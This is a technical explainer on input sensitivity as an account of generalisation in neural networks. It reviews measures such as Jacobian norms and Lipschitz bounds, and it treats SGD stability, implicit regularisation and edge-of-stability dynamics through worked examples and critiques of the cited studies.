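# Input sensitivity as an explanation of generalisation in neural networks

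## What is input sensitivity, and what is it meant to explain?

Input sensitivity is how much a neural network's output changes when its input changes slightly and its weights stay fixed. Researchers study it because it may help explain why neural networks generalise, that is, why they do well on data they were not trained on. The proposed explanation is that the usual training method tends to produce networks with low input sensitivity, and that such networks make few errors on new data.

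A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer by layer. The most common non-linear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score.

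Training starts from random weights. A loss function puts a number on how badly the network does on a set of labelled examples. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Gradient descent works out how the loss $L$ would change with each weight and moves all the weights $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers it:

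$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \nabla_w L(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

A network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong after training, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. A network with a small gap can still perform badly. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has no gap but is wrong nine times in ten. If a network interpolates, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, its training error is zero and the gap equals the test error. Many of the experiments on input sensitivity compare only networks that interpolate or very nearly do.

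Older statistical theory suggests that a model with far more weights than examples will memorise its training data and do badly elsewhere. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They switched off data augmentation and weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. With the true labels, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images and 85.75 per cent on the test images. When they replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same network with the same settings, it again reached 100 per cent on the training images, but only 9.78 per cent on the test images, which is chance level. The architecture, the number of weights and the optimiser were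 identical in the two runs, so none of these can by itself explain why the network did well on the test images after training on the true labels. The puzzle is still current, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) opens its discussion by asking how a perfect fit to the data can be harmless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly draws only a narrow lesson from the random-label result, which is that deep networks may still generalise for good reasons, but those reasons must involve the data, the training algorithm or the particular function that training produced.

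Correct labels do not guarantee a good solution either. In *Why Deep Learning Generalizes*, Badger (2022) trained a five-layer network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to minimise the loss on the training images minus the loss on test images, so that training pushed performance on the test images down. The network reached more than 90 per cent accuracy on the training images and 2.4 per cent on the test images. Ordinary training of the same network to 90 per cent training accuracy gave about 60 per cent on the test images. Good and terrible weights therefore both exist for the same correctly labelled images, and the question is why ordinary training ends at the good ones.

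### The explanation as three claims

The answer from input sensitivity is a chain of three claims.

1. Training favours weights whose outputs are stable, in the sense that small changes to the weights change the outputs only a little.
2. A network with such weights also has low input sensitivity.
3. A network with low input sensitivity has a low test error.

Badger argues for the whole chain. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, ask why SGD finds flat minima and why flat minima generalise better. A flat minimum is a set of weights where the training loss is low and rises slowly as the weights change. To answer the second question, they show that flatness limits how steeply the network's output can vary with its input near the training data. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, similarly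 reason from the parameter gradient (the derivative of the output with respect to the weights) to the derivative with respect to the input.

Any one of the claims can fail while the others hold. For example, stability in the weights does not guarantee stability in the input. The function $f(x) = wx$ is a network with one weight. Its derivative is $x$ with respect to the weight and $w$ with respect to the input. If $x = 1$ and $w = 100$, adding 0.01 to the weight changes the output by 0.01, while adding 0.01 to the input changes it by 1. An argument that connects the two kinds of sensitivity must therefore account for the sizes of the weights and inputs. The claim about training might hold for large learning rates and fail for small ones.

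The claim about test error is false unless it is limited to networks that already fit their training data. A network that gives the same output for every input has zero input sensitivity but is useless, and Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, make the same point about functions that hardly vary anywhere. Even when a network fits its training data, being flat around each training point helps it predict correctly on a new input only if that input lies near a training point and has a similar correct answer. Ma and Ying's theorem assumes that, with high probability, a test point falls within a set distance of some training point.

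For insensitivity to explain generalisation, the correct answer must also change little when the input changes slightly. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) think this is plausible for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. They warn against extending their results to tasks such as weather forecasting, where small differences in the input may matter a lot.

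Badger's version obscures this difficulty by defining generalisation as insensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input. Under that definition the third claim needs no evidence, but people want to explain the error on test data. Badger concedes that the definition "leaves something to be desired", because a test image need not be close to any training image in pixel-by-pixel distance, and offers an informal argument for such cases.

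If only part of the chain holds, part of the explanation may still be correct. Suppose that less sensitive networks make fewer test errors, but gradient descent is not biased towards stable weights. Input sensitivity would still be informative about trained networks, but their low sensitivity would need another explanation, perhaps the architecture or the data.

### Prediction, causation and algorithmic stability

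If the less sensitive networks in a collection of a thousand trained networks had lower test errors, sensitivity would be a useful predictor, especially since several of its measures need no labels. This correlation would not show that low sensitivity causes the low errors, because a third factor could drive both. For example, wrong labels in the training set can make a network's output change sharply with its input as it fits them, and can also make its predictions on new data worse. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, recommend sensitivity as a tool for choosing between networks and state that the correlation they study does not imply a causal relation.

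Controlled comparisons help to some extent. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks, systematically varying the training settings, and examined more than 40 proposed measures to look for potentially causal relationships with generalisation. A more direct test is to lower sensitivity, keep everything else as equal as possible, and see whether test error falls.

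There is also a trap in the word "stability". In learning theory it usually refers to algorithmic stability, which concerns how much the learned model changes when one training example changes. Let $A(S)$ be the model that a learning algorithm $A$ produces from a training set $S$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on a single example $z$. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call the algorithm $\beta$-uniformly stable (the letter here is changed to avoid a clash with the noise variance below) if, for all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in at most one example,

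$$\sup_z \; \mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \beta.$$

The average is over the algorithm's own randomness, and $\sup_z$ picks the example on which the two models differ most. They prove that the expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm, measured in loss, is at most $\beta$.

Two toy learning algorithms show that input sensitivity is very different from algorithmic stability. The first ignores its training data and always returns the same wildly oscillating function. It is perfectly stable, since changing a training example has no effect, but the function it returns is extremely sensitive to its input. The second returns a classifier that gives every input the label of the first training example. This classifier has no input sensitivity, but replacing that example can change every prediction.

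*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) offers a rival account of generalisation based on algorithmic stability. In this account, when the gradients of different examples agree, gradient descent produces models that depend little on any single example. Both accounts use the word "stable", but evidence for this one is not evidence for input sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues also note that uniform stability is a property of the algorithm and takes no account of the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones. Input sensitivity does not have this limit because it is a property of the trained function, which may well differ between the two runs.

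### Measuring input sensitivity

A network with $d$ input coordinates and $K$ outputs has an input-output Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$. For a single output this is the input gradient. The Jacobian norm is the Frobenius norm of the matrix:

$$\|J(x)\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}(x)^2}$$

Why sum the squares of all the entries? The reason is that the sum gives the average effect of random noise. Add to the input $x$ a small random vector $\Delta x$ whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon$. If the noise is small enough, output $i$ changes by about $\sum_j J_{ij}\,\Delta x_j$. Squaring this and adding up over the outputs gives

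$$\|J\,\Delta x\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \sum_{j'} J_{ij} J_{ij'}\,\Delta x_j\,\Delta x_{j'}.$$

Now take the average over the noise. When $j$ and $j'$ are different coordinates, the product $\Delta x_j \Delta x_{j'}$ averages to zero, because the two are independent and each has mean zero. When they are the same coordinate, it averages to $\varepsilon$. Only the squared entries remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\Delta x) - f(x)\|^2 \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = \varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

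For instance, if a network has one output and two inputs and its gradient at some point is $(3, 4)$, the Jacobian norm there is 5. Noise of variance 0.01 in each coordinate then produces an expected squared change of 0.25 in the output, or a typical change of about 0.5. Novak and colleagues derive this relation for Gaussian noise, but the derivation relies only on the noise being small, not on its being Gaussian. The relation describes an average over directions, so a perturbation chosen to change the output as much as possible can have a considerably larger effect.

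It matters where in the input space one measures. Novak and colleagues compare $x^3 \sin(x)$ with the plain function $x$. The former looks far more complicated, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is practically zero, while the latter is still a sloping line. Real data occupy only a thin, lower-dimensional part of the input space, the data manifold, and a network may behave quite differently on it and away from it. Their main measure is accordingly the average Jacobian norm at test points, taken on the probabilities $p(x)$ that come out of the softmax:

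$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{test}}} \left\| \frac{\partial p(x_{\text{test}})}{\partial x} \right\|_F$$

Dherin and colleagues use the logits $f(x)$ instead, measure at the points of the training set $D$, and square the norm before averaging. They call the result geometric complexity:

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right\|_F^2$$

The geometric complexity of a linear function $f(x) = Ax + b$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$, whatever the data. Squaring the Jacobian norms before averaging them gives extra weight to points where the function is steep. For example, two points with Jacobian norms 1 and 3 have an average norm of 2 but a geometric complexity of 5. Geometric complexity is a sampled version of the Dirichlet energy, a classical measure of how much a function varies over a region. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor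 Products* (2026) explains that computing this energy exactly would require integrating over the whole input space, which is infeasible for a large network, but that averaging over the training points gives an estimate. *On residual network depth* (2025) uses the same definition.

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) differentiate the loss instead of the output. They average the length of the loss's input gradient over the training examples, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\|\partial L(x,y)/\partial x\|_2$, where $y$ is the label, so this measure needs labels. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is a sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by the difference between the network's probability for that class and the correct value (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). When the network fits an example very confidently, these differences are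 all close to zero, so the loss gradient can be tiny even where the logits are steep.

Forouzesh and colleagues dispense with derivatives. They add Gaussian noise $\eta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate to test inputs, record how the logits change, average the change over the $K$ logits, and take the variance:

$$S = \mathrm{Var}_{x,\eta}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f_k(x+\eta) - f_k(x)\big)\right]$$

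$S$ is then averaged over networks trained from different random starts. It takes much less computation than a Jacobian, and for a single output and small noise it equals $\sigma^2$ times the average squared gradient norm. This does not hold with several outputs, because their changes are averaged before the variance is taken, so opposite changes cancel. For example, a two-class network whose logits always sum to zero would have $S = 0$ however steep each logit was.

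Another measure by Novak and colleagues counts changes of slope. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Which region an input belongs to depends on which ReLUs are switched on, so one can write down a code $c(z)$ with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Novak and colleagues take a test image, draw a closed path through 28 horizontally shifted copies of it (to stay near realistic images), and place points $z_0, \dots, z_{k-1}$ along the path. They then count the switches from each point to the next:

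$$t(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \| c(z_i) - c(z_{i+1}) \|_1, \qquad z_k = z_0$$

This count measures how often the slope changes, which is closer to curvature than the slope inside a region that the Jacobian norm measures. It is less suitable for comparing networks of different sizes, because a larger network has more units that can switch.

These measures are all averages, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures the worst case. It is the smallest number $C$ such that $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le C\,\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ in a region. For a differentiable function on a convex region (one without gaps or dents), it equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in that region, where the spectral norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. A small Lipschitz constant for the logits guarantees a small geometric complexity, which is at most $C^2$ times the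 number of input or output dimensions, whichever is smaller. The reverse does not hold, because a network's Jacobian can be small at every training point and large elsewhere.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers work with bounds. Khromov and Singh use the largest spectral norm at any training point as a lower bound and the product of the layers' separate constants as an upper bound. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the bounds were about 136 and 389, and checking a million points gave a value of 144. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, trained on ImageNet, the bounds were around 40 orders of magnitude apart. Any "Lipschitz constant" reported for a large network is therefore one of these two bounds, which are hardly comparable.

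### How rescaling changes the measures

A classifier's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on whether we use the gradient of the logit or of the probability. Suppose a two-class logistic classifier computes a logit $z = w \cdot x$, converts it to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and predicts "yes" when $z$ is positive. Let the weight vector $w$ have length 1, and consider an input whose correct label is "yes" and whose margin is 1, meaning $z = 1$. The gradient of the logit with respect to the input is $w$, which has length 1. The gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\,w$, and since $p$ is about 0.731, its length is 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197.

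Multiplying the logit by 10 doesn't change its sign for any input, so every decision and the test error stay the same. The logit gradient grows from 1 to 10. The probability rises to about 0.99995, where the curve that turns logits into probabilities is almost flat, and the length of the probability gradient is now 10 × 0.99995 × 0.0000454, or about 0.00045.

| Measure | Original | Logit × 10 |
|---|---|---|
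| Logit gradient | 1 | 10 |
| Geometric complexity | 1 | 100 |
| Output variance under noise of variance σ² | σ² | 100σ² |
| Lipschitz constant of the logit | 1 | 10 |
| Probability gradient at this input | 0.197 | 0.00045 |
| Input gradient of the loss at this input | 0.269 | 0.00045 |
| Lipschitz constant of the probability | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Decisions that change | – | none |

The original classifier is less sensitive than the rescaled one by the measures on the logit, but several hundred times more sensitive by the probability gradient or the loss gradient at this input. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking, even for two classifiers that always predict the same class.

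The probability gradient rises at some inputs and falls at others. At a point on the boundary between the classes, it rises from 0.25 to 2.5. In a test set made up of boundary points and points with margin 1, the average would rise if more than about 8 per cent of the points were on the boundary. At an input that the classifier gets wrong by a margin of 1, the probability gradient falls from 0.197 to 0.00045, just as it does at an input it gets right by the same margin, so a small probability gradient is partly a sign of confidence, whether or not the classifier is correct.

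This kind of rescaling can also happen during training. In the example, multiplying the logit by 10 lowers the cross-entropy at the correctly classified input from 0.313 to 0.000045, so a network that already classifies its training data correctly can keep reducing its loss just by enlarging its logits. Khromov and Singh followed two networks through training with cross-entropy and found that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew by factors of 63 and 40. They suggest that cross-entropy may be responsible, although they saw similar growth with a squared loss. Two networks trained for different lengths of time may therefore differ in logit scale as well as in any more important respects.

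One remedy is to divide the scale out. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, defines a normalised sensitivity, which compares the ratio of noise to signal at the output with the same ratio at the input:

$$\chi = \sqrt{\frac{\text{noise variance at output} \,/\, \text{signal variance at output}}{\text{noise variance at input} \,/\, \text{signal variance at input}}}$$

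A value of $\chi$ above 1 means the network amplifies noise relative to the signal. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies both variances at the output by 100 and leaves $\chi$ unchanged. But Labatie developed the measure for networks before training, and most of the evidence on generalisation uses measures without this correction for scale.

Researchers also disagree about whether to measure the sensitivity of the network's probabilities or its logits. Novak and colleagues chose probabilities because the logit version predicted test performance less well in their experiments, while Forouzesh and colleagues chose logits because the probability version can be misleadingly small when a network is confidently wrong. Novak and colleagues compared sensitivity with the generalisation gap in accuracy, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. Forouzesh and colleagues compared it with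 the test loss, which changes with the scale of the logits even when every decision stays the same.

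## Does gradient descent favour weights whose outputs are stable?

The first claim in the chain is that training favours weights whose outputs change little when the weights change. The three main arguments for this are based on how many starting points lead to each minimum, where gradient descent can settle, and the error that comes from taking finite steps. The first argument does not depend on the learning rate, but the other two weaken as the learning rate shrinks towards zero.

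### Basin size

The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches that minimum. Badger argues that minima that tolerate larger changes to the weights have larger basins, and that the difference in size is enormous in a network with many weights.

Badger calls a minimum more stable if one can move further from it, in any direction, before the loss changes by more than a small fixed amount. For a single weight, the loss might be a curve with two valleys, each with a flat floor and sloping sides. Valley A's floor is 2 units wide and valley B's is 4, and each side is 1 unit wide. The basins are then 4 and 6 units wide, so A's is two-thirds as wide as B's. With $n$ weights, and valleys that have the same shape in every direction, the ratio of the volumes becomes $(2/3)^n$. For 1,000 weights, which is tiny for a neural network, that is about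 1 in $10^{176}$, so a random starting point would practically never lead to A.

This result depends on the two-thirds ratio between the basin widths. If A's sides were 3 units wide, its basin would be 8 units wide, and A would have the larger basin by a factor of $(8/6)^{1000}$, or about $10^{125}$, despite being the less stable minimum. High dimension amplifies any difference in width, whichever minimum it favours. Badger assumes equal slopes for simplicity and gives no reason to expect them in real networks.

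The valleys are also equally wide in all directions. If B were wider than A in only 10 of the 1,000 directions, and the basins were box-shaped, the ratio would be $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1 in 58. Badger tries to drop the assumption about shape by using the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. For two sets $P$ and $Q$ in $n$ dimensions, let $P+Q$ be the set of all sums of a point from $P$ and a point from $Q$. The volumes $\mu$ then satisfy

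$$\mu(P+Q)^{1/n} \ge \mu(P)^{1/n} + \mu(Q)^{1/n}.$$

Adding a modest margin around a basin of any shape multiplies its volume enormously when $n$ is large. But using this to compare minima assumes that a more stable minimum has the same basin as a less stable one plus a margin, which is the point in doubt.

The argument also compares one stable minimum with one unstable minimum and leaves out how many there are of each. Suppose the loss is a sum of 1,000 separate terms, one per weight, and each term has valleys A and B. The loss then has $2^{1000}$ minima. The basin of the minimum with every weight in B is about $10^{176}$ times as large as the basin of the minimum with every weight in A. But a random starting point puts each weight in A's basin with probability 4/10, so training typically ends with about 400 weights in narrow valleys. Moving one of those weights a short way raises the loss,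 so by Badger's definition the typical endpoint is about as unstable as the minimum with every weight in A.

Two more assumptions are doubtful. A basin's volume is a guide to the probability of reaching it only if the starting points are spread evenly over the space of weights, but standard methods draw the initial weights from a narrow range around zero. The minima of a network with far more weights than examples also may not be separate points. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, assume the minima form a connected surface, citing earlier experiments that found paths of low loss between solutions. If so, training can drift along the surface, and there are no separate basins to compare.

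### The memorisation experiment

Badger gives experimental evidence that bad solutions are hard to find. The experiment, mentioned earlier, used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with 905,930 weights. It was trained to classify its training images correctly and the test images wrongly. Weights that do this also minimise the ordinary training loss, so ordinary training could in principle have found them. But reaching them took many more epochs, or passes through the data, than ordinary training needed.

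Badger also produced the effect without the real test set, by splitting the training images into two halves and pushing performance down on one of them. The network overfitted, as measured on images that were in neither half. With a milder objective, which pushed test performance down only while test accuracy was above 11 per cent (roughly chance), memorising photographs was still slow and fitting random noise was easier. Increasing the number of images from about 2,500 to 10,000 made photographs harder to memorise and noise easier to fit.

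These results fit the idea that bad minima have small basins, but a simpler explanation is that the changed objective is a harder task. The network has to get one set of photographs right and a very similar set wrong, so whatever it learns from one set tends to hurt its performance on the other. Its accuracy on the test images is 2.4 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that guessing would give, so it must have learned something about the classes in order to avoid the right answers. The number of epochs therefore measures how hard this task is, not how large the basins are under the ordinary loss.

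Badger did not measure input sensitivity or report how much either network's performance changed when its weights were perturbed. The closest measurement is the size of the loss gradient in the first layer, which ended at about 0.000005 after ordinary training and 0.005 after memorisation. But this gradient is zero at every exact minimum, sharp or flat, so it may have been larger after memorisation only because that network was further from convergence. Badger acknowledges that a small gradient is not the same as stability.

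### Linear stability

Ma and Ying ask which minima SGD can stay at. The one-dimensional case with ordinary gradient descent contains most of the idea. Near a minimum at $w = 0$, the loss is approximately $\frac{1}{2}Sw^2$, where $S$ is the curvature. The gradient is $Sw$, so a step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha S w_t = (1 - \alpha S)\,w_t.$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $1 - \alpha S$ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature $S$ must be less than $2/\alpha$. If $S$ is exactly $2/\alpha$, the weight jumps back and forth forever. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. If it is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so the weight converges while alternating between sides of the minimum. If it is 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so a displacement of 0.01 becomes −0.015, then 0.0225, and keeps growing. Gradient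 descent cannot settle at that minimum unless it lands on it exactly.

With many weights, the curvatures in different directions are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The largest is called the sharpness, and the same limit of $2/\alpha$ applies to it.

When a network interpolates its training data, a limit on the curvature of the squared loss also limits how strongly the outputs react to the weights, as the first claim requires. For one example and a single weight, the loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$ has second derivative $(f')^2 + (f-y)f''$ with respect to the weight. Interpolation means $f = y$, so the second term vanishes, and the curvature averaged over the training set is the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to the weight.

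SGD is more restrictive, because a minimum that is stable on average may be unstable for particular batches. Let $h_i$ be the squared parameter gradient for example $i$, still with one weight, and let bars denote averages over the training set. If each batch contains $B$ examples drawn independently, a step multiplies the squared displacement on average by

$$1 - 2\alpha\bar{h} + \alpha^2\left[\frac{\overline{h^2}}{B} + \left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)\bar{h}^2\right].$$

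For the displacement not to grow, this must be at most 1. Because $\overline{h^2}$ is at least $\bar{h}^2$, it follows that $\bar{h} \le 2/\alpha$, the same limit as before. Dropping the last term in the brackets and using this limit gives $\overline{h^2} \le 4B/\alpha^2$. Ma and Ying prove the general version. Let $h_{i,j}$ be the squared derivative of the output on example $i$ with respect to weight $j$, and let $\overline{h_j^k}$ be the average of its $k$-th power over the training set. If a minimum is stable in the sense that the $k$-th moments of the displacement stay bounded, then for every weight $j$

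$$\overline{h_j^k} \le B^{k-1}\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}\right)^k.$$

A larger learning rate tightens the limit for every $k$. A smaller batch tightens it only for $k \ge 2$, where it rules out minima at which a few examples have very large gradients. Suppose there are 100 training examples, $h$ is 2,000 for one and 0 for the rest, and the learning rate is 0.1. The average of $h$ is 20, which equals the limit for $k = 1$. The average of $h^2$ is 40,000, which equals the limit for batches of 100 but exceeds the limit of 400 for batches of one. With batches of one, one step in a hundred multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −199, so SGD leaves the minimum.

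Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. As the theory predicts, larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to give solutions with smaller parameter gradients.

The theorem is still much weaker than the first claim. It sets a ceiling but doesn't show that SGD favours some minima below it over others. The ceiling applies to each weight separately, so for a network with a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, it allows an average squared parameter gradient of 20 million in total. The analysis also covers only SGD near a minimum where the quadratic approximation holds, and Ma and Ying note that SGD could instead oscillate further out.

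The proof also relies on the squared loss, and the ceiling need not hold under cross-entropy. For the two-class classifier of the previous section, the curvature at a well-fitted example is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the squared parameter gradient of the logit. At a logit of 10, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.000045, so a curvature limit of 20 allows a squared gradient of about 440,000. A confident classifier can therefore be at a flat minimum even when small changes to its weights change its logits a lot.

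Because the stability condition averages over examples, it leaves another gap, which *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) identifies in two-layer networks. A unit can satisfy the condition by switching on for very few training examples, even if its weights are not small. The paper also shows that stable solutions generalise when the data are spread evenly over a ball, but that the guarantee becomes very weak as the number of input dimensions grows. Real images are not spread out like that, so the result limits what stability alone can guarantee but does not predict how image classifiers behave.

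### Implicit gradient regularisation

Gradient descent moves in straight steps, while the path of steepest descent usually curves. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, work out the effect of this difference. They compare gradient descent with gradient flow, the continuous path that one would get from infinitely small steps. Following the flow for a time $\alpha$ takes the weights from $w$ to

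$$w - \alpha\nabla L + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}H\nabla L + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. A gradient step gives only $w - \alpha\nabla L$. Now look for a modified loss $\tilde{L}$ whose flow agrees with the step up to terms in $\alpha^2$. It must satisfy $\nabla\tilde{L} = \nabla L + \frac{\alpha}{2}H\nabla L$. The gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, and therefore

$$\tilde{L} = L + \frac{\alpha}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

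Gradient descent behaves approximately as if the loss included a penalty on its squared gradient. In the one-weight example with a curvature of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step multiplies the weight by 0.5. Gradient flow would multiply it by 0.607 on the original loss and by 0.535 on the loss with the penalty, which is closer to the actual step.

The penalty is zero at every minimum, because the gradient is zero there, so it cannot make one perfect fit better than another. Barrett and Dherin say that it does not help gradient descent escape from local minima, but it can change the path that training takes, and so where training ends. They illustrate this with the model $f(x) = abx$, which has two weights and is trained on one example. If $x = 1$ and the correct output is 1, every pair with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly. The squared parameter gradient is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the pair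 (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). In their simulations, larger learning rates led to endpoints with smaller $a^2 + b^2$.

Barrett and Dherin also trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared networks that fitted the training data exactly, each at the point in training where its test accuracy was highest. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller loss gradients and higher test accuracy. They also lost less accuracy when Barrett and Dherin multiplied every weight by random noise. This is direct evidence that larger learning rates give more stable weights, but it doesn't show that the gradient penalty is the cause.

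There is a further problem. The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while the first claim is about the gradient of the output. For a batch of $B$ examples with squared loss, let $e_i$ be the error on example $i$ and $g_i$ its parameter gradient. Then

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_i e_i^2\|g_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i\neq j} e_i e_j\, g_i\cdot g_j.$$

The first sum penalises large parameter gradients. The second, made up of cross terms, depends on whether the examples pull the weights in the same direction, and it can be negative. If two examples have errors of 1 and parameter gradients of 10 and −10, the first sum contributes 50 and the second −50, so the penalty is zero even though both outputs are very sensitive to the weight. Dherin and colleagues accordingly say that the pressure applies to the parameter gradients when the cross terms are positive or small compared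 with the gradient norms. In a classifier with several logits, there are also cross terms between the logits of a single example.

Smaller batches help here. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to SGD, and the cross terms between examples disappear when each batch contains one example. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021) use this version in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* and point out that the factor $e_i^2$ makes the pressure strongest where errors are large, as they are at the beginning of training. If an example's error falls from 1 to 0.1 and its parameter gradient stays the same, the pressure from that example falls to a hundredth of what it was. Any effect on the final weights must therefore come mostly from early training.

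### The edge of stability

More recent work on full-batch training supports the linear stability argument and weakens the case for implicit gradient regularisation. In a typical run from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with a learning rate of 0.01, which set the stability limit at 200. The sharpness rose steadily and reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate and the loss went up, as the one-dimensional analysis predicts. But training did not diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle began again. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

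Why does the sharpness drop? Consider the loss $\frac{1}{2}sx^2$, where $x$ and $s$ are both weights and $s$ is also the curvature in the $x$ direction. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $\frac{1}{2}x^2$. As $x$ jumps from one side to the other, its average is zero, but $x^2$ is always positive, so every step lowers $s$. The same thing happens in a network. If the weights oscillate around $\bar{w}$ by an amount $x$ in the sharpest direction $u$, the gradient is approximately

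$$\nabla L(\bar{w}) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar{w}).$$

The middle term averages out but the last one remains, so gradient descent lowers the sharpness whenever it oscillates, and more strongly when the oscillations are larger. Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations to get a smooth path, the central flow, which follows the loss gradient but never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds $2/\alpha$.

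Their derivation was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent. Letting the learning rate go to zero would not work alone, because the stability threshold $2/\alpha$ would grow without bound and training would never reach it. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) reports that, in tests on three types of network, the central flow and related models stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than a model that leaves out the effect of oscillations.

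These results show that the ceiling on sharpness is real and acts during much of training, not only near a minimum. They also show that gradient descent does not generally move towards flat regions, because sharpness tends to rise when it is below the ceiling. Cohen and colleagues do not explain why. Halving the learning rate doubles the ceiling, so with a small enough learning rate, sharpness may never reach it. If a network generalises without having reached the ceiling, the ceiling cannot be the reason. Badger makes a similar objection to explanations that rely on finite steps.

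The gradient penalty does less well. Cohen and colleagues found that the modified loss describes gradient descent slightly better than the original loss while training is stable, but fails at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. In the one-weight example, with a curvature of 25 and a learning rate of 0.1, the modified loss predicts that each step shrinks the weight to 0.4 per cent of its value, but the weight actually grows by half and changes sign.

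Barrett and Dherin added a squared-gradient term to the loss of an image classifier, which raised its test accuracy by more than 12 per cent, and they took this as support for their theory. But Cohen and colleagues show that such a term also lowers the ceiling on sharpness, in one run from 200 to about 78. The better test accuracy could therefore come from the lower ceiling rather than directly from the penalty.

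Cohen and colleagues used full batches and small datasets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and chose not to study generalisation. Others have seen similar dynamics with SGD, but SGD does not yet have an equivalent of the central flow.

### Adam

Most large networks are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with large recent gradients therefore take relatively small steps and can remain stable at higher curvature.

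Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of the gradient itself. They found that the effective sharpness, which is the curvature after rescaling each weight by its step size, stays near the stability limit. The ordinary sharpness has no fixed ceiling, but oscillations still reduce it. RMSProp moved to regions of lower curvature than a version of its flow without this effect.

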